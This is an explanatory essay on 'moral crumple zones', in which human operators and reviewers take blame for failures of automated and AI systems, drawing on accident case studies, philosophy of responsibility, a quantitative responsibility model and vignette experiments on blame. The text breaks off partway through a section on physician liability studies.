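# Moral crumple zones and the strain of accountability without control in review roles

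## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a position in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term in a study of accidents in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars. It has since entered debates about artificial intelligence, because organisations that automate a decision often keep a person to check it. A bank, for instance, may use software to score loan applications and pay an employee to approve or overturn each result. That employee is a reviewer, someone whose job is to check, approve or override the output of an automated or AI system. If reviewers answer for errors that they could neither see nor prevent, they are in roughly the same position as the operators Elish studied. Evidence is needed to establish whether they are in that position,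 and whether it wears them out or leads them to approve whatever appears on the screen.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility "may be misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over an automated system. The metaphor comes from cars, whose front ends are designed to crumple in a collision and absorb the force, reducing harm to the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology, or at least its reputation for working. Elish wrote that this may happen by accident or by intention. She did not argue against automation as such, and in a footnote she credited highly automated aircraft with making air travel much safer.

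### Three Mile Island

Her first case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. At about four in the morning, the plant's second reactor lost the flow of water that carried heat away to the steam generators. The reactor shut down, and when pressure rose in the cooling circuit, a relief valve opened to release it, both as designed. The valve then jammed open, and water needed to cool the core began to escape.

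The operators had no good way of knowing this. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated later that year, found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators also could not read the water level around the core. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the vessel that held the core had no level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. Staff inferred the level from the pressurizer, a separate tank that regulates pressure in the circuit. (Elish places the missing gauge on the steam generator tank, but on both accounts the operators had to guess from an indirect reading.) The pressurizer looked full while the core was losing water.

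Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators had learned in training to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Over a third of the core melted. More than 100 alarms had gone off, with no way to tell the important ones from the trivial, and some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel. According to the President's Commission, an operator had complained about the control room the year before, and the company had changed nothing. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck at another plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed on a warning about the correct response.

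Elish then compared this history with the press coverage. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. An Associated Press story on the regulator's inquiry opened with how operators had turned a minor accident into a major one and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Even the President's Commission, which faulted the company, the manufacturer and the regulator, wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

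The Commission also concluded that the core would have survived despite the stuck valve if nobody had cut back the emergency pumps, and it noted that the operators had overlooked other signs of a leak. So the operators did cause the damage, in one ordinary sense of the word. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes being a cause of an event from being liable to moral or legal sanction for it. To be a cause, an action needs only to be a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The operators' decision meets that test, and so does the jammed valve. Sanction ordinarily requires more, including control over what happened and knowledge of it. This distinction helps to show what remains of Elish's complaint. At Three Mile Island, the press went from saying that the operators had caused the damage to blaming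 them for it, without asking what they could have known.

### Air France Flight 447

The second case is harder for Elish's argument because the people in it had more power to act. On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The A330 is fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's controls send instructions to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal mode, the computers block any input that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits. If a sensor fails, the aircraft switches to a mode called alternate law, in which the pilots have direct control and lose several of those protections.

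The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, describes the sequence of events. The captain left the cockpit at around 2:02 a.m. Shortly after 2:10, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The remedy for a stall is to push the nose down, but he kept pulling back. The captain returned a minute and a half after the trouble began. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14.

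Several features of the cockpit made recovery harder. Elish recounts that neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and that at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The stall warning also stopped once the nose had risen so far that the computer treated the sensor reading as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. However, AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the alarm had earlier sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and that the crew never referred to it. Elish herself wrote that the pilots should have had the knowledge and the time to recover, but she argues that years of monitoring an autopilot had left the two junior men with little practice at flying by hand, and that they had to take over when they were least ready.

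The BEA stated that the purpose of its investigation was not to apportion blame. Yet five of the six events in its summary of causes concern what the crew did or failed to do, and American news outlets based their stories on those. Elish cites a CNN report that began with the pilots' confusion and did not mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about icing in the probes and had begun replacing them.

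Elish traces the pattern partly to how regulators certify autopilots. On her reading of the American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the human pilot a specified time to take over. The rules cover the software but not the handover, in which a surprised crew must work out what has happened and respond. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. A separate American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and it stayed the same for decades while computers took over most of the flying. The certification guidance Elish cites is an American circular for small aeroplanes, which do not include the A330, so her argument is better read as an account of how such rules assign failure than as a finding about this aircraft's certificate.

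A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but on May 21, 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The court faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and Air France for failing to train its pilots for it. It did not rule out errors by the crew, but the presiding judge said that nothing could be held against them. Both companies, which had blamed the pilots throughout, said they would appeal, as Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reported. The judgment may not stand, but for now it supports Elish's view that the early coverage misplaced the blame, and it suggests that a legal process can reverse the error, here after seventeen years.

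### When the operator escapes blame

Elish gives the Therac-25 as an example of an automated system without a moral crumple zone. This computerised radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting it had delivered none, so the technician would give the dose again. The technician's typing contributed to the overdoses, much as the operators' choices contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, but the *New York Times* headline attributed them to a computer mistake, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

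Elish drew from this contrast some conditions under which a moral crumple zone is likely to form. One is early publicity. The press had to explain Three Mile Island within days, whereas the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. Another is the operator's position. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain. The reactor operators and the pilots knew something was wrong and had controls they could use, so an outsider could easily imagine them doing better. The last condition is that the system performed as designed. The Therac-25 did not, but at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, by Elish's account, the automation did broadly what its makers intended, and the fault lay in the design itself or in the handover to a person.

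Three accidents are too few to establish these conditions, and they differ in too many other ways to tell which difference mattered. Elish's later example fits the last condition badly. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, attention turned to the safety driver although investigators had found failures in the software. The condition about the operator's position seems the most useful for thinking about reviewers. A reviewer who saw the output and clicked "approve" is much easier to blame than someone who had no information, even if what the reviewer saw was not enough to judge by.

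The evidence has other limits, most of which Elish stated. She examined press coverage and public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, and left aside theories of legal liability. She chose well-known accidents and quoted telling headlines, but did not count how often coverage blamed operators or compare it with coverage of accidents without automation. She wrote that new kinds of harm to workers were at stake, but did not measure anyone's stress. Her article gives good reason to look for moral crumple zones, but leaves open how common they are and how they affect the people in them.

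### Three neighbouring ideas

A moral crumple zone resembles a scapegoat, but Elish insisted that she meant something more. People can make a scapegoat of almost anyone, often deliberately and for reasons unrelated to the person's job. A moral crumple zone belongs to a position in a system, so whoever replaces the pilot or reviewer inherits the exposure to blame, even if nobody plots against them. It also typically benefits the technology, which looks sound when an accident is put down to human error.

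Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for cases in which an automated system causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed, because nobody had enough control over the outcome or enough knowledge of it. That term concerns who deserves blame, while Elish's "moral crumple zone" concerns who receives it. When a responsibility gap makes blame hard to assign, it may fall on the nearest operator. But a moral crumple zone can also form without a responsibility gap. At Three Mile Island, managers who had tolerated known faults and a regulator that had failed to pass on warnings could have been held responsible, but the headlines blamed other people.

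A liability sink is the person, typically a clinician or an operator, who is held legally liable when an automated system contributes to harm. A doctor who follows a diagnostic program's mistaken advice and then loses a negligence suit would be one, even if the public never heard about the case. The pilots of Flight 447, by contrast, died in the crash and paid no damages, but the public blamed them for years. A reviewer may face legal liability, public blame, a reprimand from a manager, or some combination of these.

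### From the cockpit to the review desk

Elish's operators ran machines, while most reviewers only judge what a machine has produced, but she also touched on this second kind of work. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars should change lanes by themselves only after the driver had approved the manoeuvre by clicking the turn signal. The computer would choose the action, and the click would make the driver responsible for it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that compares AI systems with earlier technological disasters, extends the argument to AI in general: placing a "human in the loop" shifts liability onto users and contractors while the providers disclaim harms further down the line. The paper argues by analogy with cases such as Chernobyl and the Uber crash, so it shows that scholars find the parallel persuasive but not that reviewers in fact take the blame.

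Testing the parallel requires separating accountability, authority and epistemic access, which job descriptions tend to run together. Suppose the bank employee sees an applicant's name, income and credit score, along with the software's recommendation to refuse the loan. She has accountability if she must answer to others for the outcome and faces praise or sanctions for it. She has authority if she has the recognised power to change, stop or refuse the system's output without being penalised for using it. If the bank lets her overturn refusals but marks her down for each one, she lacks authority. She has epistemic access if she has the information and understanding to judge whether the output is right. She lacks it if she cannot find out why the score is low, even if she is free to overturn the refusal.

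Porter and colleagues propose that a duty attached to a role should be practically achievable, given the person's capabilities and the support available. Their example of a duty that fails this test is having to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. A reviewer's duty to catch errors that the screen does not show would fail for the same reason.

The worry about reviewers is an argument in four steps:

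1. When an automated decision goes wrong, blame falls on the reviewer.
2. The reviewer had little control over the decision, for want of authority, epistemic access or both.
3. The mismatch between blame and control causes strain, and in time perhaps burnout, a work-related state of exhaustion that usually comes with cynicism and a reduced sense of effectiveness.
4. Strain, or fear of blame, turns review into routine approval.

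The first two steps together mean that the reviewer is in a moral crumple zone, and Elish's cases illustrate both steps for operators. The third step belongs to the psychology of work, where researchers have long studied the effects of jobs that combine high demands with low decision latitude, or little control over the job. No single study appears to have followed reviewers through all four steps, so each step needs its own evidence, and the argument fails if any of them is wrong.

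The last step involves two different mechanisms. An exhausted reviewer may start rubber-stamping, approving outputs without forming an independent judgment because approval takes the least effort. A frightened reviewer may make defensive decisions, choosing whatever will be easiest to justify afterwards even when another option looks better. Agreeing with the software is often the easiest choice to justify, and in those cases an observer can't easily tell the two apart. Their behavior differs when agreeing is riskier for the reviewer. If the bank punishes its employee for loans that go bad but never for loans refused, a frightened reviewer will overturn the software's approvals, while an exhausted one will let them through.

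## How can one tell how much control a reviewer has?

How much control a reviewer has depends on what she can change and what she can know. A bank's job description may give the employee who reviews its loan decisions the final say, but that only describes what the bank expects of her. Philosophers make fair blame depend on the same two things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, they usually hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it (the control condition) and knew enough about what they were doing (the epistemic condition).

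In the entry's example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill with Mary on it, and she falls. On a strict reading, John is to blame only if he knew the button would start the treadmill and was aware of the moral significance of pressing it, or if his ignorance was his own fault. Many philosophers reject the strict reading, and this dispute matters most for careless reviewers. A reviewer who clicks "approve" may be in John's position, because she knows she is releasing a decision but may have no way of knowing it is wrong. People seem to apply both conditions to themselves. In a drone-monitoring experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

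### Four requirements of effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) adapted these conditions to people who oversee AI systems. They took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argued that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to do that reliably.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For software that rates university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard a rating and report the problem to the supplier. She lacks causal power if she can only watch, or if she has what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. They distinguish these from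 options that are real but unattractive. A bank employee who loses marks for every refusal she overturns therefore has causal power but lacks authority, and checking only for causal power would miss the penalty.

Epistemic access here includes knowing, though not necessarily completely, what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to. A bank employee who has the whole file but only a few seconds to read it can fail this requirement. Even a full file and ample time may not be enough if she sees the system's recommendation first. Sterz and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which suggests that a judge who has seen a defendant's high risk score will tend to notice information that agrees with it.

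Self-control is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. It fails when a reviewer is severely short of sleep, or when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, as it might while watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as one thing that weakens both self-control and epistemic access. If reviewing exhausts people, the job can take away part of what would make it fair to blame them.

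A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks she is there to catch. An extreme example of a reviewer without them is a racist who oversees university admissions and overturns high ratings for applicants of colour. The job itself can also undermine fitting intentions. A hiring manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfair rankings has duties that may conflict. Sterz and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that reviewers who must report every override may let errors pass when they expect to have no good explanation for intervening. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of work design, adds that more motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

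On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. So if the bank says that its employee should have caught a bad decision, it implies that she had the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. If she lacked any of these, the bank can't fairly blame her for missing the decision or cite her as a safeguard. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe such an arrangement as an illusion of human control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

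All four requirements come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, so two honest assessors could disagree about the same reviewer. They also warn against treating their account of responsibility as a legal definition, and the law has its own tests of a reviewer's authority.

### A gate or a switch

Control also depends on where the reviewer stands in the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate two positions that people often confuse. A human is "in the loop", as a kind of gate, if the process can't produce a decision without her contribution. This is the employee's position if the bank's software sends out a refusal only after she has confirmed it. A human is "on the loop", as a kind of switch, if the process runs by default without her but she can prevent, change or override what it produces. The employee is in this position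 if the software sends out the refusal at five o'clock unless she stops it. Baum and Laux think the human's role differs in kind between the two arrangements, although a well-known scale of automation levels puts them just one step apart.

A reviewer who clicks to approve every decision without judging it oversees nothing, even if no decision can go ahead without her. Baum and Laux argue that someone outside the process who is ready and able to intervene may protect people better. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight work, adopts their distinction and draws the same conclusion about routine approval.

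The reviewer who acts as a gate is still easy to blame. A wrongful refusal letter would not have gone out without her click, so she is a cause of it in the sense that Porter and colleagues use. But her click was just as necessary for every correct refusal she has confirmed, so its necessity is no evidence that she could have told the wrongful one from the rest.

The employee who must sign off every decision may also have to watch for faults in the software, so she oversees a process that she helps to run. Baum and Laux warn that she can then lose the critical distance she needs. They describe a similar problem for a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the clinician may come to recognise danger largely in the system's terms. The clinician can still override the system, but no longer with fully independent judgment, and effective oversight requires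 some independence.

### Measuring the reviewer's share

These accounts give assessors questions to ask, while *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a numerical measure of responsibility. It addresses the gap between role responsibility, the duties for which an operator is answerable, and causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to what happens. The gap can open because operators lack authority or can't understand the system. It can also open when they have full authority, if the automation and chance leave their actions little effect on the outcome.

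The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. Let Z be the action finally taken, and let Y stand for everything that the automation has measured, inferred and recommended. The human's share of causal responsibility is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the automation's variables. Douer and Meyer assume that the system has no other source of noise, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the human. A score of 0 means the automation completely determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of the automation.

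Suppose the bank's software recommends refusing 300 of every 1,000 applications, and the employee always agrees. Anyone who knows the recommendation knows the outcome, so her score is 0. Now suppose she reverses a random 5% of the recommendations, turning 15 refusals into approvals and 35 approvals into refusals, for a total of 320 refusals. The entropy of a decision with a 32% chance of refusal is 0.904 bits. Someone who knows the recommendation is uncertain only about whether she will reverse it, and the entropy of that 5% chance is 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95), or 0.286 bits. Her score is 0.286 / 0.904, or about 0.32. It is much higher than 5% because it compares amounts of uncertainty rather than counting cases.

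The same arithmetic gives scores for other invented reviewers of this software:

| What the reviewer does | H(Z \| Y), in bits | H(Z), in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Reverses a random 5% of recommendations | 0.286 | 0.904 | 0.32 |
| Reverses 5% of refusals and 5% of approvals, all of them mistakes | 0.286 | 0.904 | 0.32 |
| Tosses a coin for every applicant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
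| Reverses every recommendation | 0 | 0.881 | 0 |

The score measures how much a reviewer influences the action, but not whether that influence is good. An expert who finds 50 real mistakes gets the same score as someone who picks 50 cases at random, and a reviewer who decides by coin toss gets the highest score. The score also defines influence narrowly. A reviewer who reverses every recommendation changes every outcome but scores 0, because the recommendation still predicts exactly what she will do.

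To measure the quality of review, an organisation can plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend this as one of several indicators in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They also caution that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is good or the reviewers are not really checking, and that organisations should not confuse the two.

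Douer and Meyer applied their formula to a simplified autonomous weapon. The software and a human operator each try to tell targets from harmless objects, and the operator makes the final decision. They assumed that the operator was perfectly rational and knew how good the software was. Even so, the operator's share fell below 20% once the software was more than twice as sensitive as the human to the difference between targets and other objects, and it approached zero at three times. The share rose again when the operator and the software's designers weighed mistakes very differently, because the operator then had reason to disregard the software's advice. When the software was three times as sensitive, a large difference of this kind raised the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

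If the model is right, a bank that installs better software can reduce its reviewers' control without changing their job description. Two laboratory experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) give the model some support, because the share it predicted was related both to what participants contributed and to how responsible they felt.

In the weapon example, the score was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only abort it, because the same information flowed either way. A reviewer who must approve each action can therefore score the same as one who can only stop it. However, the model ignores time, and an operator who has seconds to abort an attack is in a worse position than one who can prevent it by doing nothing.

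### Blame in a cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When an alert indicates that one of the factory's 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor triggers the alert for a container that still holds milk. Flushing it ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can go and look inside first, but a needless check delays production by 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels.

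Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day on average, so the control room receives about 144 true alerts a day and one false alert a month. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty nine times in ten. Yet even when an operator thinks there is milk left after an alert, the probability that the container is empty is 99.8%. The expected loss is then about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who follows it has a causal responsibility of zero. Douer and colleagues calculated this figure for an ideal operator and did not measure what the factory's own operators did.

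They then gave written scenarios to five people at the factory: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. In one scenario, an operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and the factory lost 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator thought the operator in the scenario bore little responsibility, but the supervisor and the two senior managers assigned full responsibility. When the loss was only 2,000 shekels and the alert more plausible, the supervisor and the managers assigned partial responsibility. In another scenario, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found that the container was empty after all. Most respondents thought this was the right thing to do, but the supervisor, the chief financial officer and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay.

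In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and the managers faulted the operator for the 10,000-shekel loss because they thought the operator should have consulted him. The calculation compares only flushing with a physical check, so a quick call might still have been worthwhile. But an operator who called about every alert would make roughly 144 calls a day to prevent one mistake a month. When the managers judged the operator, they knew which alert was false, but the operator didn't know that when it arrived. Douer and colleagues call the five answers anecdotal, and one respondent for each job is too few to establish how managers in general assign blame.

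### Willing and careless reviewers

A manager might reply that the reviewer accepted the job and its duties, and that some reviewers are careless. Derivative responsibility can account for the first point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes it as applying when a person did not meet the conditions for responsibility at the time of an act but met them at a suitable earlier time. A driver who is too drunk to steer can be responsible for a crash because he was sober when he decided to drink before driving. Philosophers call this "tracing" responsibility back. If a reviewer took the job knowing that the screen would hide the errors she had to catch, her responsibility might trace back to that choice.

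Tracing requires her to have known this at the time, though. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe (2011) discusses Manuel Vargas's objection that many apparent cases of tracing do not meet the epistemic condition. Timpe thinks the problem is much less serious than Vargas does, but it could easily arise for a new reviewer. When she signs her contract, she may have read a job description that promises her the final say and never seen the screen. Accepting the job does give her role responsibility, but not the power or information that the job lacks. She can fairly answer for the duties she is able to perform, such as reading the file and reporting the faults she notices.

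Carelessness is a better ground for blame. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, notes that ignorance usually excuses a person unless the person is culpable for the ignorance. Suppose the bank employee can open each applicant's full file with one click and has time to read it, but never does. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of such cases. Volitionists would blame her only if she was aware that she ought to find out more. Attributionists would blame her if her ignorance came from a lack of moral concern. So if she stopped opening files out of indifference and never realized she ought to read them, attributionists would blame her and volitionists would not. If she cares about the applicants but is too exhausted to notice what she is skipping, neither group would blame her. Rudy considers the volitionist idea of control too restrictive and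 ties control to a person's capacities, so it would presumably matter whether she was still capable of noticing.

A careless reviewer and a powerless one can both have a ResQu score of zero. The ideal operator at the cheese factory scores zero because obeying the alert is the best choice available, while the employee who never opens a file scores zero because she does not try. Comparing a reviewer's actual score with the score a diligent person would get with the same screen, time and powers would be more informative. If the diligent person would also score close to zero, more care would have made almost no difference, and blaming the reviewer for the outcome is hard to justify. If the diligent person would often depart from the software and the actual reviewer never does, something has gone wrong, and the cause could be carelessness, exhaustion or fear of a penalty for overriding.

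That comparison averages over many cases, but people usually look for someone to blame after a single one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) offers two measures of a person's causal responsibility in one past interaction. They could help an investigator judge how much the employee contributed to a particular refusal, but not whether she had reason to know it was wrong. Her share of the blame also does not reduce anyone else's. Sterz and colleagues accept that a reviewer and the organisation that deploys the system can both be responsible for the same risk, if both had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with it. Proof that the employee was careless would therefore not clear a bank that knowingly left faulty software running.

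## Do people blame the human overseer more than the machine or its makers?

Outsiders usually blame the human more than the machine when both miss the same danger, but not when the machine alone makes the mistake. Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which participants read a short invented case and judge the people and machines in it. The cases involve cars and hospitals rather than loan applications, but a driver who supervises an autopilot has much the same task as a reviewer.

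### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad and Levine (2020) ran five vignette studies about a car that kills a pedestrian. The cars of most interest had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who had to monitor the first and correct any errors. A human or a machine could fill either role. In some stories, the primary driver stayed on a course that would hit the pedestrian, and the secondary driver failed to swerve. In others, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

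The first study had 786 American participants, recruited online. When both drivers had made a mistake, participants rated humans about 17 points higher than machines, and a second study found nearly the same gap. Whether the human had been driving or monitoring made no consistent difference.

The machine also received less blame when it had a human partner. In the second study, participants gave a machine that did all the driving an average of 75.6 points of blame. They gave it 59.5 for the same mistake when a human was there to monitor it. This is the closest the experiments come to Elish's claim that the person in a moral crumple zone protects the technology.

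However, the gap between human and machine shrank in later studies. It was about 11 points among 375 people who read the story as a realistic newspaper article. It was only 2.6 points when Awad and Levine repeated that version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who rated both drivers in the mid to high sixties. Of the 40 demographic groups they examined, 33 blamed the human more. The representative sample is the best guide to what the American public thinks, and it suggests only a slight preference for blaming the human.

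The results were quite different when the secondary driver steered a safe car into the pedestrian. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. So if a machine overrides a person who was doing the right thing, people mostly blame the machine.

### Blaming a driver who had little chance to react

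Unlike Awad and Levine's study, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) varied how easily the human could have prevented the crash, by changing how attentive the driver was. The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story about Robyn, whose car has driven itself successfully for a long time. The car then meets a situation it can't handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. In one version, Robyn has been watching the road throughout. In the others, Robyn has been using the entertainment system or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

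Participants rated the responsibility of the car, its manufacturer and Robyn from 0 to 100. The statistical analysis put the car about 65 points below Robyn and the manufacturer about 56 points below. Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to take control. Yet those who thought Robyn less able did not hold Robyn significantly less responsible, and they did not shift responsibility to the manufacturer. It also made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to look at a screen or had drifted off.

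Ability may still have a modest effect. The study's 99% confidence interval allows for a driver rated 50 points less able to receive up to about 11.5 points less responsibility. Even that effect would leave most of the gap between driver and manufacturer in place.

Many participants justified their ratings by saying that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and should have supervised it as the manual required. The few who mentioned human limitations, such as slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible. The story did not explain how badly people monitor automation over long periods, and most participants had little or no experience driving such a car. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether better information would change people's minds.

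They also cite earlier studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its maker if the driver had no steering wheel, pedals or button to override it with. Outsiders therefore seem to care much more about whether the person had a control than whether the person could have used it in time. If people judge office work the same way, the bank employee's "reject" button would expose her to blame even if she had only a few seconds for each application.

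### The Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to Awad and Levine, neither the car nor the driver detected the pedestrian in time. The software identified the need to brake a few seconds before the collision but did not brake, and the driver braked too late.

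The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found several faults in the design. The software had detected the pedestrian earlier but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to delay emergency braking briefly in case of a false alarm. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was in control. The driver was therefore the last safeguard, and she was looking at her phone.

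The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

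The driver deserved a substantial part of the blame. She had a brake pedal and a view of the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver probably could have avoided the pedestrian or at least reduced the force of the impact. Unlike the daydreaming Robyn, she could have avoided her distraction by putting the phone away.

But Uber had given her a job in which lapses of attention were predictable, and it had switched off a system that might have compensated for one. Its managers and engineers made those choices with far more time to think than she had on the road, so they share the blame. The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because the driver had real control and misused it. The outcome does fit, since the driver was convicted of a crime and the company was not.

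Press coverage had also focused on the distracted driver. After a Tesla driver died in an earlier crash in 2016 while using Autopilot, rumours spread that he had been watching a *Harry Potter* film. According to Awad and Levine, further investigation found no evidence for this. The federal road safety regulator did not find Tesla at fault for that crash either.

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a civil jury assigned the driver the larger share of the fault for a fatal crash but also held Tesla partly liable. The car had killed a young woman in Florida while Autopilot was on and the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. Tesla said it would appeal. Awad and Levine had expected juries to be biased towards clearing the manufacturer when car and driver both make mistakes. The verdict shows that a driver's obvious mistake doesn't always fully protect the manufacturer from liability, though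 one case can't establish what juries usually do.

### Doctors who disagree with the AI

Studies of medical liability test something narrower, whether an AI system's advice changes how people judge the doctor. They show when following that advice protects the doctor, but they can't show whether people would blame the doctor more than the software's maker, because participants don't divide the blame between them.

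Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed their checks. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher score implied less liability.

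In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts commonly leave the decision to a jury. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, sorted by the treatment the patient received.

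| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, Tobia and colleagues | US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first American sample, participants rated the doctor 1.22 points more favorably when the AI supported the doctor's decision, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose improved the rating by a further 0.68 points, so the AI's support mattered more to these participants than whether the doctor followed normal practice.

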